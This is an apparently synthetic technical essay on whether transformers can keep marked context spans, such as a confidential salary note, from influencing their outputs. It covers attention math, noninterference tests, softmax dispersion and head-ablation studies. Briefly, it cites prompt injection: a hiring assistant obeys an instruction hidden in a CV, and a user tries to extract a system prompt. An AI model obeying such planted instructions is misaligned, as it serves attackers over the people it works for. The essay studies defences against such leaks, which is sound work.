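# Fuzzy in-context retrieval and leaky information barriers inside transformers

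## How a transformer reads its context, and what a barrier would have to do

A large language model produces text one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, called the context. The context often mixes material of very different standing, such as a developer's instructions, a user's question, company documents and web pages fetched by a search tool. Most large language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. To find the useful parts of its context, a transformer compares the current position with earlier ones for similarity and copies in a blend of information from those that match.

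An information barrier is any mechanism meant to stop marked text in the context, called the protected span, from influencing some or all of what the model computes or writes. A company may want a barrier to keep a personnel file out of an answer, or to block instructions planted in a web page (an attack known as prompt injection). Text that must be held back entirely can be left out of the prompt. A barrier is harder to build when one passage must have no effect but a similar passage beside it must stay fully usable.

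A small example contains most of the difficulty. An office assistant receives a prompt with three items in this order:

- A project memo: "The billing migration slips from January to March. Keller takes it over from Brandt."
- A confidential salary note: "Now that Keller is running the billing changeover, which has moved back to spring, Keller's salary rises to $142,000."
- A question: "Who is in charge of the billing migration, and when will it happen?"

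The correct answer is Keller, in March, and it should come only from the memo. The note repeats both facts in other words and adds a third, the $142,000 figure, which must stay out of the answer. An assistant that mentions $142,000 has obviously failed. Answering "Keller, in the spring" is also a failure, though a less visible one, because "spring" came from the note. If the assistant replies that it has no information about the migration, the barrier has blocked the memo as well as the note.

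### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that this first vector doesn't depend on context, so "bank" starts with the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a business on a high street. The vector then passes through a series of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

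Each part reads the vector, computes something and adds the result to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since every layer reads from it and writes to it. Each token position has its own stream. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities.

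Because the design is additive, information that enters a residual stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. They saw hints that a few heads and neurons do this, but nothing in the architecture guarantees it. This is a problem for a barrier, because once a trace of the salary note reaches a position outside the note, it stays there by default.

A rule called the causal mask also limits each position to reading itself and earlier positions. Only the last position can therefore read the whole context. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) observes that this makes it the natural place to look for any computation that depends on all of the input. The mask also makes the order of documents matter, because the memo's vectors can contain information from the note only if the note comes first.

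### Where a head reads and what it writes

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The query at the current position *i* meets the key at each readable position *j*, and the head computes

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

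weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing large enough to stall training. The middle line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is a weighted sum of the values. A fourth matrix converts this sum into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position *i*.

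Suppose a head at the end of the question scores the memo's "March" at 4, the note's "spring" at 3 and an unrelated word at 0. The softmax gives weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so roughly a quarter of what this head copies comes from the confidential note. If training lowered the score for "spring" by 5, its weight would fall to about 0.002. In exact arithmetic, no finite penalty can bring the weight to zero, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. A score of minus infinity gives a weight of zero, and Vaswani and colleagues implement the causal mask by overwriting the forbidden scores with minus infinity before the softmax.

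The formula separates into two halves. Queries and keys determine where a head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit and show that each can be studied separately. One can record a head's attention weights on one run, freeze them, and then examine what the head copies.

A barrier could block either the attention scores or the values, but blocking only the values is not enough. If the salary note's values were blanked and its keys left in place, the note would contribute no content but would still take a share of the attention weight. "March" would keep its weight of 0.72, instead of the 0.98 it would have without the note. The head's output would then depend on how strongly the note's wording matched the question, which is information about the note. Removing the note's score would remove both its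 content and its term in the softmax denominator.

The model learns in training what counts as a match. Some heads favour a fixed distance, such as the previous token. Others, called "induction heads", complete repeated patterns, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these also work in a fuzzy form, on text that is merely similar. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) starts from the problem that the standard score depends only on the vectors of the two tokens, with no term for who supplied either one. The tokens in the heading "confidential" above the salary note have keys and values like any others.

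Information can also travel in several hops. In layer 5, the word "migration" in the question may pick up a trace of "spring" from the note. In layer 9, the last position may attend to "migration" and pick up that trace without attending to the note. A barrier that stops only the last position from attending to the note does not block this route. An effective barrier has to stop every position outside the protected span from attending to it, at every layer and in every head.

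Even that is enough only if attention is the only way information moves between positions. Some recent hybrid models also have a recurrent component that carries a running state from each token to the next, so information from the note can reach later tokens through that state without attention.

### Stored keys and values

When a model writes an answer, each new token attends to everything before it. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions, so the keys and values at those positions stay the same from step to step. Serving software computes them once and stores them in memory, in the KV cache.

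A barrier that deletes the salary note's keys and values from the cache after the model has read the whole prompt, but before it begins to answer, can still leak. The question comes after the note, so the cached entries for the question's tokens may contain information from the note, and the deletion leaves those entries intact. A barrier that depends on labels also has to carry the labels into the cache, or the system can't tell where each entry came from.

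### How researchers look inside

Three methods supply most of the evidence about what a model does with its context. The crudest is ablation, in which researchers disable a component by setting its output to zero or to its average and see what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads across 34 transformers. A drop in performance shows that the model depended on the head for that task. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because a second head may do the same job.

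*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a finer-grained method, activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one input and on an alternative input, then reruns the alternative with one component's activation copied from the first run. In the office example, the two inputs could differ only in the salary, $142,000 in the first and $108,000 in the alternative. If copying the output of a single head moves the prediction towards $142,000, that head carries information about the salary.

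A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses the common linear version, which multiplies the vector by learned weights and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the information is present. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, though the model may not use it. A failed probe doesn't rule the information out. *BASIS* (2026) notes that linear probes test whether a property is present in linearly separable form, so they would miss information encoded another way.

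### Containment, legitimate recall and the strict standard

Two quantities describe how well a barrier works. Containment is how completely the barrier prevents the protected text from having influence where it should have none. Legitimate recall is how well the model can use the context it is allowed to use. A result about one means little without the other, because either is trivial to achieve alone. A model can have perfect containment by ignoring its whole prompt, and leaving out the barrier preserves all of its recall.

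Computer security has a strict definition of containment, and it is older than language models. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out the version that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in the 1980s. The system is a machine that receives a sequence of actions from different parties. Take the full sequence α and form purge(α, v), which is α with every action deleted that should not affect party v. The system is secure if v sees the same outputs in both cases:

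output after α = output after purge(α, v)

This is noninterference. The definition compares two runs and does not mention any mechanism, so it applies to a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

In a transformer, however, deleting the salary note from the prompt moves the question to an earlier position, which changes the computation even if the note had no influence. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, therefore replaces the note with other text of the same token length. Noninterference then requires every internal vector outside the replaced span to stay identical, whatever the span contains. Russinovich built a barrier that blocks all attention from outside a marked span into it and checked this property on ten models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters. Several were recurrent hybrids, which needed a recomputed state as well as a mask. The vectors matched bit for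 bit. The plain models could recover all eight test facts that appeared only inside a span, but they recovered none with the barrier on.

Noninterference holds for a fixed length and position, so the model may still respond to the note's presence and length. Length can reveal information, and Russinovich suggests padding spans to standard sizes where that matters. Noninterference also protects a particular stretch of text rather than a fact. If Keller's salary had also appeared in the memo, a perfect barrier around the note would not have hidden it.

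Two weaker tests often stand in for noninterference. The first is whether the secret ever appears in the output. The reply "Keller, in the spring" passes, but so would a reply whose tone or choice of detail shifted because of the salary. The second is whether a probe can recover the protected text. In Russinovich's measurements of three models trained to ignore marked text, a probe at the final layer had accuracies of 0.027, 0.045 and 0.027, against 0.025 for guessing. Yet swapping the marked text for other text of equal length still changed the output logits on all 40 test documents in all three models. The changes were 14 to 24 times smaller than in the same models before that training, and zero when attention into the marked text was blocked outright.

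Tests of the output can also overstate leakage. One of the trained models answered yes about 30% of the time when asked whether a document mentioned something that appeared only in the hidden text, but the untrained model answered yes to the same questions 34.8% of the time about documents that did not contain that text. An apparent 5% verbatim leak consisted of phrases that the hidden text shared with the rest of the document, and a model that could not read the hidden text scored the same. The same mistake is easy to make with the salary note, because an answer that says "Keller" overlaps with the note without drawing on it. A leakage figure needs a baseline from a model that has no access to the hidden text.

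Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GIF* that strict noninterference is too strong a requirement for agents, meaning models that use tools and act over many steps, because any token may weakly affect any later one. A rule that treats every possible influence as contamination soon marks nearly the whole context as unusable. They instead measure influence in bits, by slightly perturbing a passage's embeddings and estimating how much one could learn about the perturbation from the model's next token. In their example, a hiring assistant obeys an instruction that an applicant hid in a CV. The hidden instruction contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, the employer's criteria 27 and the neutral text 16.

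This conflicts with Russinovich less than it seems to. A hiring assistant has to read the CV, so the CV should influence its answer, and the problem is to tell wanted influence from unwanted. A question about the migration can be answered without the salary note, so it is reasonable to require that a span like that have zero influence. The measure in bits also describes only small changes around one particular prompt, so a low figure does not guarantee that replacing $142,000 with a very different sum would leave the answer unchanged.

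### What a gate can depend on

Every barrier contains a gate, a rule or learned behavior that determines what gets through. Gates differ most in what they respond to.

A gate keyed to meaning acts on what the text is about. It might be a separate classifier that removes anything concerning pay, or a tendency trained into the model. Such a gate can catch a salary anywhere, even in a document that nobody thought to mark. But the note's clause about Keller and the changeover means nearly the same as the memo, so a gate based on meaning can't easily stop one and pass the other.

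The easiest gate to add, and probably the most common, is an instruction in the prompt, such as "do not use the salary note". *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) gives a typical case, in which a developer includes an order never to reveal the prompt and a user asks for the prompt's first sentence. The instruction is itself a string of tokens in the context. It doesn't change the attention formula, and any effect it has comes from how the model learned to respond to such sentences.

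A third approach is to switch off a component of the model, usually a set of attention heads. This requires knowing which heads carry the protected text. It also removes everything else those heads carry, so if the same head fetches "spring" from the note and "March" from the memo, switching it off loses both.

Finally, a gate can be keyed to origin and position. The software that assembles the prompt knows which tokens came from the salary note, because it put them there, and it can pass that label along without anyone judging the content. Gupta argues that the gate then depends only on whether a source has the right to influence a given computation, and not on whether the text is malicious, as it would if it were keyed to meaning. The label can drive a hard mask, which sets the attention weight between chosen positions to exactly zero. *Origin Is All You Need* instead gives each token one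 of four source labels and adds a learned number to the attention score for each pairing of labels. Because that number is finite, some weight remains after the softmax. A gate keyed to origin can therefore block attention exactly, but only if it uses the label in an exact way, as a hard mask does.

Research on these mechanisms supports three answers to whether a barrier can be selective. The first is that every barrier a model learns will leak, because attention matches by similarity and gives some weight to everything it can read. The second is that the leak occurs through a few attention heads, so switching them off stops most of it while the rest of the model keeps working. The third is that a gate based on where text came from can be exact, because it never has to tell similar passages apart. These answers are inferred from separate results, not taken from a debate among researchers.

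## The case that similarity-based attention makes every learned barrier leak

A learned barrier has to work through the same attention formula as the rest of the model. An instruction or fine-tuning to ignore marked text can only lower the protected span's attention scores, and the softmax turns every finite score into a positive weight. That weight may be too small to matter, but the problem becomes serious when the protected text resembles the permitted answer. Scores measure similarity, so a paraphrase of the answer scores nearly as high as the answer itself, regardless of who owns it. The model also repeats the read in many heads and layers, and the barrier has to hold in all of them.

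### A single read in numbers

The office assistant is allowed to use the project memo but not the salary note. Suppose a head at the end of the question gives the memo's "March" a score of 10 and the note's "spring" a score of 8, and the prompt also contains 1,000 unrelated tokens that score 2 each. The exponentials of these scores are about 22,026, 2,981 and 7.4. Dividing each by the sum over all the tokens gives the attention weights in the first row of this table, and the other rows add more unrelated text.

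| Unrelated tokens | "March" (permitted) | "spring" (protected) | All unrelated tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.97 |

In the first row, the note supplies 9% of what the head copies. To bring that below 0.1%, training would have to lower the score of "spring" from 8 to about 3.4, not far above the score of an unrelated word. But the head should still give a high score to the same sentence in a document that the assistant may use. It can do both only if the note's keys carry some trace of the word "confidential" and the head has learned to respond to it.

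Adding unrelated text doesn't help. "March" gets 7.4 times the weight of "spring" in every row, because that ratio depends only on the gap of 2 between their scores.

The last column shows another way to leak. Each unrelated token in the first row has a weight of only about 0.0002. If 400 of them came from a confidential file on some other subject, that file would have a combined weight of 0.09, as much as the paraphrase. Zhan, Chen and Shang (2026), in *ResKV*, dealt with the same effect while compressing the KV cache. They write a head's output as

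output = (N_kept + N_dropped) / (Z_kept + Z_dropped)

where Z is a sum of exponentiated scores and N is the same sum with each term multiplied by its value vector. Dropping low-scoring tokens from the cache removes their share of both sums. When Zhan and colleagues used part of the memory budget for a compact summary of the dropped tokens, results improved in all 32 of the settings they report on one long-document benchmark and 63 of 64 on another. Tokens that scored too low to keep had evidently been contributing something useful. A confidential file could contribute in the same way.

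Measurements on trained models support the premise that similar text is the main competitor for attention. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer context, asked for the code, and varied only the surrounding text. Neutral filler had almost no effect on four of the models, and one still answered at least 96% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of filler. In that model, at 2,048 tokens, one sentence giving the river a different code cut the probability of the right answer to about a quarter. Sentences in the same format about other nouns made little difference.

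Liu also tracked the heads that attended most to the true sentence. They placed between 0.51 and 0.77 of their weight on it, depending on the model, when it stood alone, and between 0.17 and 0.31 when it appeared among competing sentences. The salary note is the most damaging kind of competitor because it answers the same question with a different word.

All of this concerns a single read. Suppose training cuts the attention weight on the note to 0.001 in every head of a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. At the last position alone, 1,024 heads read the note and add their outputs to the same residual stream. If those outputs all point in the same direction, they add up to roughly one full read of the note. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel and leave about 0.03 of a read. Trained heads probably fall between these cases, and some produce large outputs from positions they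 barely attend to, so the attention weights alone don't determine how much of the note gets through.

### Why a longer context dilutes both items

The falling weights in the table follow from a general result. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, consider a head that reads n tokens whose scores all lie between a minimum m and a maximum M. Write δ for the spread M − m, and θ for the temperature, a number that divides every score before the exponential (1 in the example). Then every weight satisfies

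(1/n) · exp(−δ/θ) ≤ weight ≤ (1/n) · exp(δ/θ)

The numerator of any weight is at most exp(M/θ), and the denominator is a sum of n terms, each at least exp(m/θ). Dividing exp(M/θ) by n·exp(m/θ) gives the upper bound, and exchanging m and M gives the lower one. With a fixed spread, every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the context grows, which Veličković and colleagues call dispersion. In the example, δ is 8, and with 100,000 unrelated tokens the upper bound is 0.0298. "March" has a weight of 0.0288, so no choice of scores within that range could give it a much larger weight.

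The lemma requires bounded scores, which transformers have. Veličković and colleagues prove that the scores in every layer stay within a fixed range, however long the input is, because a model draws its tokens from a finite vocabulary and processes them with continuous functions. In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) prove the same 1/n behavior when the exponential is replaced by any smooth positive function that doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

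The larger a head's spread, the longer the context must be before the bound matters. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and found an average spread of 5.69 across its heads. A head with that spread can give any one token at most about 7% of its attention weight in a file that long. But the widest spread was 14.78, and the upper bound for that head doesn't drop below 1 until the context passes 2.6 million tokens. The most selective heads can therefore stay selective over very long contexts, which fits Liu's finding that neutral filler did little harm.

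The lower bound proves that a barrier leaks, because it keeps the note's weight above zero at any finite length. The upper bound means that a long enough context makes the note's weight negligible, but it makes the memo's weight negligible too. Veličković and colleagues show how much dilution reduces recall. They trained a network with one attention head to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16 and report which of ten classes it belonged to. The network was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 22.6% on sets of 4,096, and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, where guessing would score 10%.

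### Crosstalk between stored items

The same problem appears in the older theory of associative memory, in which one retrieves a stored value by presenting its key. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, begin with the simplest version, which adds all its key-value pairs into one matrix. Presenting key kᵢ returns

vᵢ (kᵢ · kᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ (kⱼ · kᵢ)

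The left-hand term is the signal. The sum is noise from every other stored pair, called crosstalk, and it vanishes only if the other keys are perpendicular to the one presented. At most d keys with d entries can be mutually perpendicular, so a memory with more than d pairs must have some overlap. For N pairs with random keys, Zhong and colleagues find that the ratio of noise to signal, measured in squared lengths, is about N/d. With 1,000 pairs and 64-entry keys, the ratio is about 16.

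Softmax attention does far better because it exponentiates the match. With the usual scaling, the ratio becomes

N / exp(2(√d − 1))

or about 0.0008 for the same 1,000 pairs and 0.08 for 100,000. The key dimension needed for accurate recall then grows only with the square of log N, where the simple memory needs it to grow with N. These low figures are compatible with the 0.23 that unrelated tokens take in the first row of the table, because random values point in different directions and largely cancel. The values in a single confidential file, which share a subject, may cancel much less.

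The calculation assumes that keys are independent of one another, and a paraphrase is the clearest case in which they aren't. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, separate the two sources of noise. They study a memory that represents each key with R features and measure recall by the cosine between the retrieved value and the true one, where 1 is perfect:

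cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (N − 1)/R + Σ_{j≠i} Kᵢⱼ²)

Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between two stored keys and equals 1 when they are identical. The (N − 1)/R term comes from representing keys with too few features. It shrinks toward zero as the memory size R grows, but the similarity term does not. If the note's key had a similarity of 0.9 to the memo's, that pair alone would limit the cosine to about 0.74.

That figure isn't a prediction for a transformer, because the memory Zhang and colleagues analyze compresses everything into one fixed matrix, while softmax attention keeps every key and value separate and can favor the better match more strongly. The distinction between the two kinds of noise still seems useful. Larger keys help keep unrelated text apart, but they don't separate two passages whose keys are close because the passages mean the same thing. Experiments have also measured this kind of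 interference in language models. Zhang and colleagues' remedy for it is to change the representation or the way the memory is organized. For a barrier, that would mean making the keys differ according to who may use the text.

### How much key dimension selection needs

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how much capacity a layer needs to pick out the right items reliably. The setting has m possible items and m′ relations, each of which means "when at this item, attend to that one". The layer receives any subset of the items and must find the related ones in it. Its budget is the total key dimension D, the number of heads times the length of each head's keys. For residual stream vectors with w entries, Adler proves that, up to a constant factor, the layer needs at least

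D ≈ (m′ / w) · log(m² / m′)

A counting argument shows roughly why the query and key matrices need a minimum size. They contain 2wD numbers, which can take only a limited number of settings at a fixed precision, and every possible choice of m′ relations among the items needs at least one setting of its own. Adler also constructs layers that come close to this minimum. With softmax, the construction for cases where each item has one target needs an extra factor of log m, because the right item must outweigh everything else in the context.

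Splitting a fixed total key dimension among several heads helps even when each item has only one target. There are more items than dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and a head that serves many items collects noise from all of them. In one test, Adler used 6,144 word vectors from GPT-2 and compared networks with the same total key dimension but different numbers of heads. At the larger total dimensions, networks with one head either failed completely or stalled near 81% accuracy, while those with several heads were close to perfect.

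Adding heads also increases the number of heads that read each token. In Adler's softmax construction, a head with no part in a given relation still spreads its weight over the context, giving each of ℓ tokens about 1/ℓ on average. A layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads. In the example's context of 1,002 tokens, the 95 heads unrelated to the billing migration would together give "spring" a weight of about 0.09, which happens to equal the weight it gets from the head that matched it.

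These bounds don't rule out a learned barrier, and in one respect they suggest it would add little to the requirement. A model could treat "spring" in a permitted document and "spring" in a protected one as two different items, much as Adler suggests doing for the same token at different positions. The number of items doubles, but if the model only has to learn relations to the permitted copies, m′ stays the same and the requirement rises only through the logarithm. However, Adler's main construction gives items random vectors, most of which are nearly perpendicular, whereas the two copies of "spring" would start with the same embedding and differ only by whatever earlier layers add to mark one as protected. If that difference is small, the two will still have similar scores.

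### Sharper selection

If soft selection is the problem, the obvious fix is to make it sharper. Halving the temperature in the example doubles every score, which gives "March" 0.98 of the weight and "spring" 0.018. Other methods sharpen attention more as the context grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures over very large collections of text to dispersion, and tries multiplying the scores by s · log n, with s starting at 0.43. Applied to the example's scores, that would cut the note's weight to about 0.003 with 1,000 unrelated tokens and 0.00005 with 100,000.

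Some functions produce exact zeros. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) describes several, including one that replaces the exponential with a function that cuts off at zero. *DashAttention* (2026) uses the entmax family, which includes sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from all scores and sets any negative results to zero. For scores of 10, 8 and 2, the threshold is 9, so "March" gets a weight of 1 and "spring" gets exactly 0 without a mask.

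All of these gains depend on "March" having the higher score. Suppose the user asks, "Who is running the billing changeover, and when?" This question shares its wording with the salary note, so "spring" in the note might score 10.5 against 10 for "March" in the memo. At the original temperature, with 1,000 unrelated tokens, the note gets 0.55 of the weight and the memo 0.34. Halving the temperature raises the note's weight to 0.73, and at zero temperature, where the head reads only its top-scoring token, the note gets all of it. Sparsemax gives the note 0.75. A shortlist of the most relevant documents, which *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* also tests, would probably include the note, because it is one of the two best matches for the question.

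Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, call two items in such a near-tie "score-aliased", meaning that their scores differ by less than some small amount. They warn that a low temperature can commit a head to the wrong one. They also calculate that if N distractors have random, normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the right item's score must grow roughly as σ√(2 log N) to stay ahead of the best of them. That requirement is modest, rising from 3.7σ for 1,000 distractors to 4.8σ for 100,000. But the calculation assumes random distractors, and a paraphrase scores close to the top even in a prompt with only two documents.

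Sharpening also makes attention unstable when two scores are almost equal. Mudarisov and colleagues show that a shift of ε in such scores changes the weights by about ε divided by the temperature. A small rewording of the question or the note could therefore switch which document the head reads.

The most direct test of sharper selection is in Mohsenvand's *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026). Mohsenvand retrained the network that Veličković and colleagues had used to pick the highest-priority item, again on sets of at most 16 items, and then tested it at zero temperature, which removes dispersion completely. On sets of 4,096 items, the network was right only 36.3% of the time.

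The cause was a small error in the learned scores. Within each of the ten classes, an item's score rose with its priority, but each class also had its own constant offset, between 1.9 and 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. In a set of 16, neighboring priorities are typically around 60 thousandths apart, so the offsets almost never mattered and training did not remove them. Among 4,096 items, the typical gap is only about a quarter of a thousandth, so near the top of the list the network ranked items by class instead of priority. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy to within half a percentage point. Mohsenvand's networks did up to 18.5 points worse than the published ones before any sharpening, so the explanation is better supported than the exact figure of 36.3%.

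Another network in the same study shows that sharp reading is reliable when the quantity being read is exact. The network compared priorities directly inside the layer but was trained with a soft count of the comparisons, and its accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. When the same weights were read at zero temperature, the network was right on at least 99.96% of sets. A version trained with hard comparisons from the start had at least 99.95% accuracy at every size tested, up to 16,384 items.

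A barrier based on learned scores resembles the 36.3% network. The office assistant's heads might learn to score confidential text lower by a small margin that was enough for every pair of documents in training. A closer paraphrase, or a question worded like the note, could then erase that margin. The exact comparisons worked because the priorities were given as numbers. An ordinary prompt doesn't include a number for whether the assistant may use each token, so the model has to infer permission from the surrounding text.

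### Where the argument stops

A positive weight need not change the answer. In one of Liu's models, the loss stayed near zero until attention to the true sentence fell to about 0.35, roughly half its usual level, and then rose steeply. Similarly, an assistant whose heads give "spring" a weight of 0.09 may well still answer "March". Liu recorded attention without intervening on it, so the threshold is a correlation, and it may differ in larger models. Still, it suggests that later parts of the network can tolerate a fair amount of interference.

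The argument is therefore much stronger against noninterference than against looser standards. Noninterference forbids any change outside the span, and even a small attention weight on the note changes the vector that a head writes, unless the changes cancel exactly. Russinovich's trained barriers fit this pattern: output logits shifted on every test document, even though probes could barely recover the hidden text. If the requirement is only that "spring" never appear in the answer, the mathematics does not imply that a well-trained barrier must fail.

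Computers also round very small numbers to zero, so softmax weights are always nonzero only in exact arithmetic. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that, at any fixed precision, a softmax can produce only a limited number of nonzero weights. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) shows that in an idealized one-layer model with a long enough input, rounding leaves only the tokens with the top score. But rounding does little to help a barrier. In 16-bit half precision, a term rounds to zero only if its score is at least about 17 below the highest, a wider gap than any that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B. The paraphrase's score is only 2 below the highest. Rounding removes the least similar text first, so the salary note would be among the last text removed.

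Attention weights that are zero because of rounding or sparsemax also depend on what the note contains. Noninterference requires the weight to be zero whatever the note contains, but rewording the note to match the question more closely could make the weight nonzero.

A hard mask is different because it replaces the score with minus infinity, which makes the spread δ infinite and the lemma's lower bound zero. Veličković and colleagues include such a mask, the causal one, in their description of GPT-style attention, and their theorem applies to the tokens that a position can still read. The proof of a leak therefore covers barriers that a model learns as lower scores, but not a mask that software imposes from outside.

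## The case that the leak sits in a few attention heads that can be switched off

The proof that learned barriers leak assumes that every head always attends to the protected text and passes some of it on. Whoever runs the model can break that assumption by switching a head off. The head then outputs exactly zero, whatever its attention scores, so it passes on nothing from the salary note. The main evidence that a few heads carry most of the unwanted influence comes from research on how irrelevant text distracts language models.

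### Contextual entrainment

A model becomes more likely to write a word once that word has appeared in its context, even if the word has nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this effect contextual entrainment and measured it in GPT-2 XL and four of Meta's Llama models. One of their questions was "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and they put one of four kinds of context in front of it:

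- Related: "On the inside, bananas are white."
- Irrelevant: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- Random: the single token "Promotion".
- Counterfactual: "On the inside, bananas are green."

Each context contains a distractor, a wrong answer the model might pick up (here "white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" and "green"). Distractors became more likely in all four conditions. Without the context, they typically had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could multiply these by 10 to 100. Even a random token given alone as the context became more likely. Its average probability rose from 0.034% to 0.35% in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and about a hundredfold, from 0.0035% to 0.36%, in the version Meta trained to follow instructions.

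A word with a probability of 0.35% will rarely become the answer, so entrainment of this size would seldom make an assistant output $142,000. But the effect violates noninterference, and someone who can see the model's token probabilities might use it to test guesses about the salary.

Induction heads don't fully explain the effect. They copy a word when the text before it recurs, and nothing in the mango question repeats text that came before "Promotion". False statements also raised their distractors more than true ones did, so meaning affects the size of the rise.

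### Searching for the responsible heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, far too many to test every combination. Testing them one at a time would miss heads that matter only together. Niu and colleagues use training to find the combination. They give each head a gate that multiplies its output by 1 or 0 and leave the model's own weights unchanged.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves numbers in small steps, so it can't directly adjust a gate that jumps between 0 and 1. Each gate therefore has a learnable number behind it. On each pass, the method adds random noise to that number, converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, and opens the gate if the value is above one half. When updating the number, training treats the gate as though it had moved smoothly with that value. The quantity to minimize is, in words,

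loss = logit(distractor) − logit(correct answer) + λ · (share of heads switched off)

The logit difference rewards switching off heads that favor the distractor. The last term discourages switching off more heads than necessary, and λ sets how strongly.

For questions about countries and their capitals, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Niu and colleagues then tested these heads on questions not used in the search. The table gives the averages.

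| | All heads on, no context | All heads on, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distractor | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Rank of the distractor in the vocabulary | 1,757 | 37.5 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

The context raised the distractor's logit by 4.24 with all heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. In one example, the model was told in context that the capital of Germany is Moscow and was asked for the capital of Nigeria. Switching off the heads moved "Berlin" from the second most likely next word to the 53rd, and "Moscow" from the fourth to the 68th.

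The other rows suggest that containment was less complete. With the heads off, adding the context still moved the distractor's rank from 1,707 to 1,290. It also raised the correct answer's logit by 1.72, more than the 1.17 it added with the heads on, so information from the context was clearly still reaching the output by other routes. Switching off the heads made the wrong answers much less competitive, but it had little room to improve accuracy. The correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, which means the model was already answering almost all of these questions correctly.

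The side effects were mostly small. On ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, average accuracy went from 56.3% to 55.5%. Accuracy at correcting misspelled words after two examples fell from 94.6% to 91.6%, where an answer was correct if it was among the model's top three predictions. When only the top prediction counted, accuracy at naming the country of a landmark fell from 72% to 54.5%, while accuracy at naming a country's language rose from 37% to 60.3%. Niu and colleagues consider this stricter count unreliable because many of the questions have more than one acceptable answer. That objection is fair for questions such as the color of an apple, but it applies less clearly to the location of a landmark.

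### Whole sentences and larger models

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the work to whole sentences and to 26 models from seven families. For example, Liu and Chu might put "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" They then measure how much more likely the model becomes to reply with the Paris sentence, using the change in log-probability averaged over the sentence's tokens.

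They searched for heads in six models, with a separate set of gates for each of 16 types of factual relation. They defined the shared heads as those switched off in at least 8 of the 16 searches. These made up 2% to 4% of all heads. On average across the six models, the context raised the log-probability of its own sentence by 2.02 per token, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. Switching off the shared heads cut the rise to 1.11, which makes each token about three times as likely. Switching off the same number of random heads left the rise at 2.01.

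The relation-specific sets did better, with an average rise of 0.05, but the values ranged from +0.69 in one model to −0.48 in another. A negative value also shows influence, because it means that the sentence's presence in the context made the model less likely to write it. For example, if a model avoids the word "spring" because the salary note contains it, the barrier has not kept the note out of the computation.

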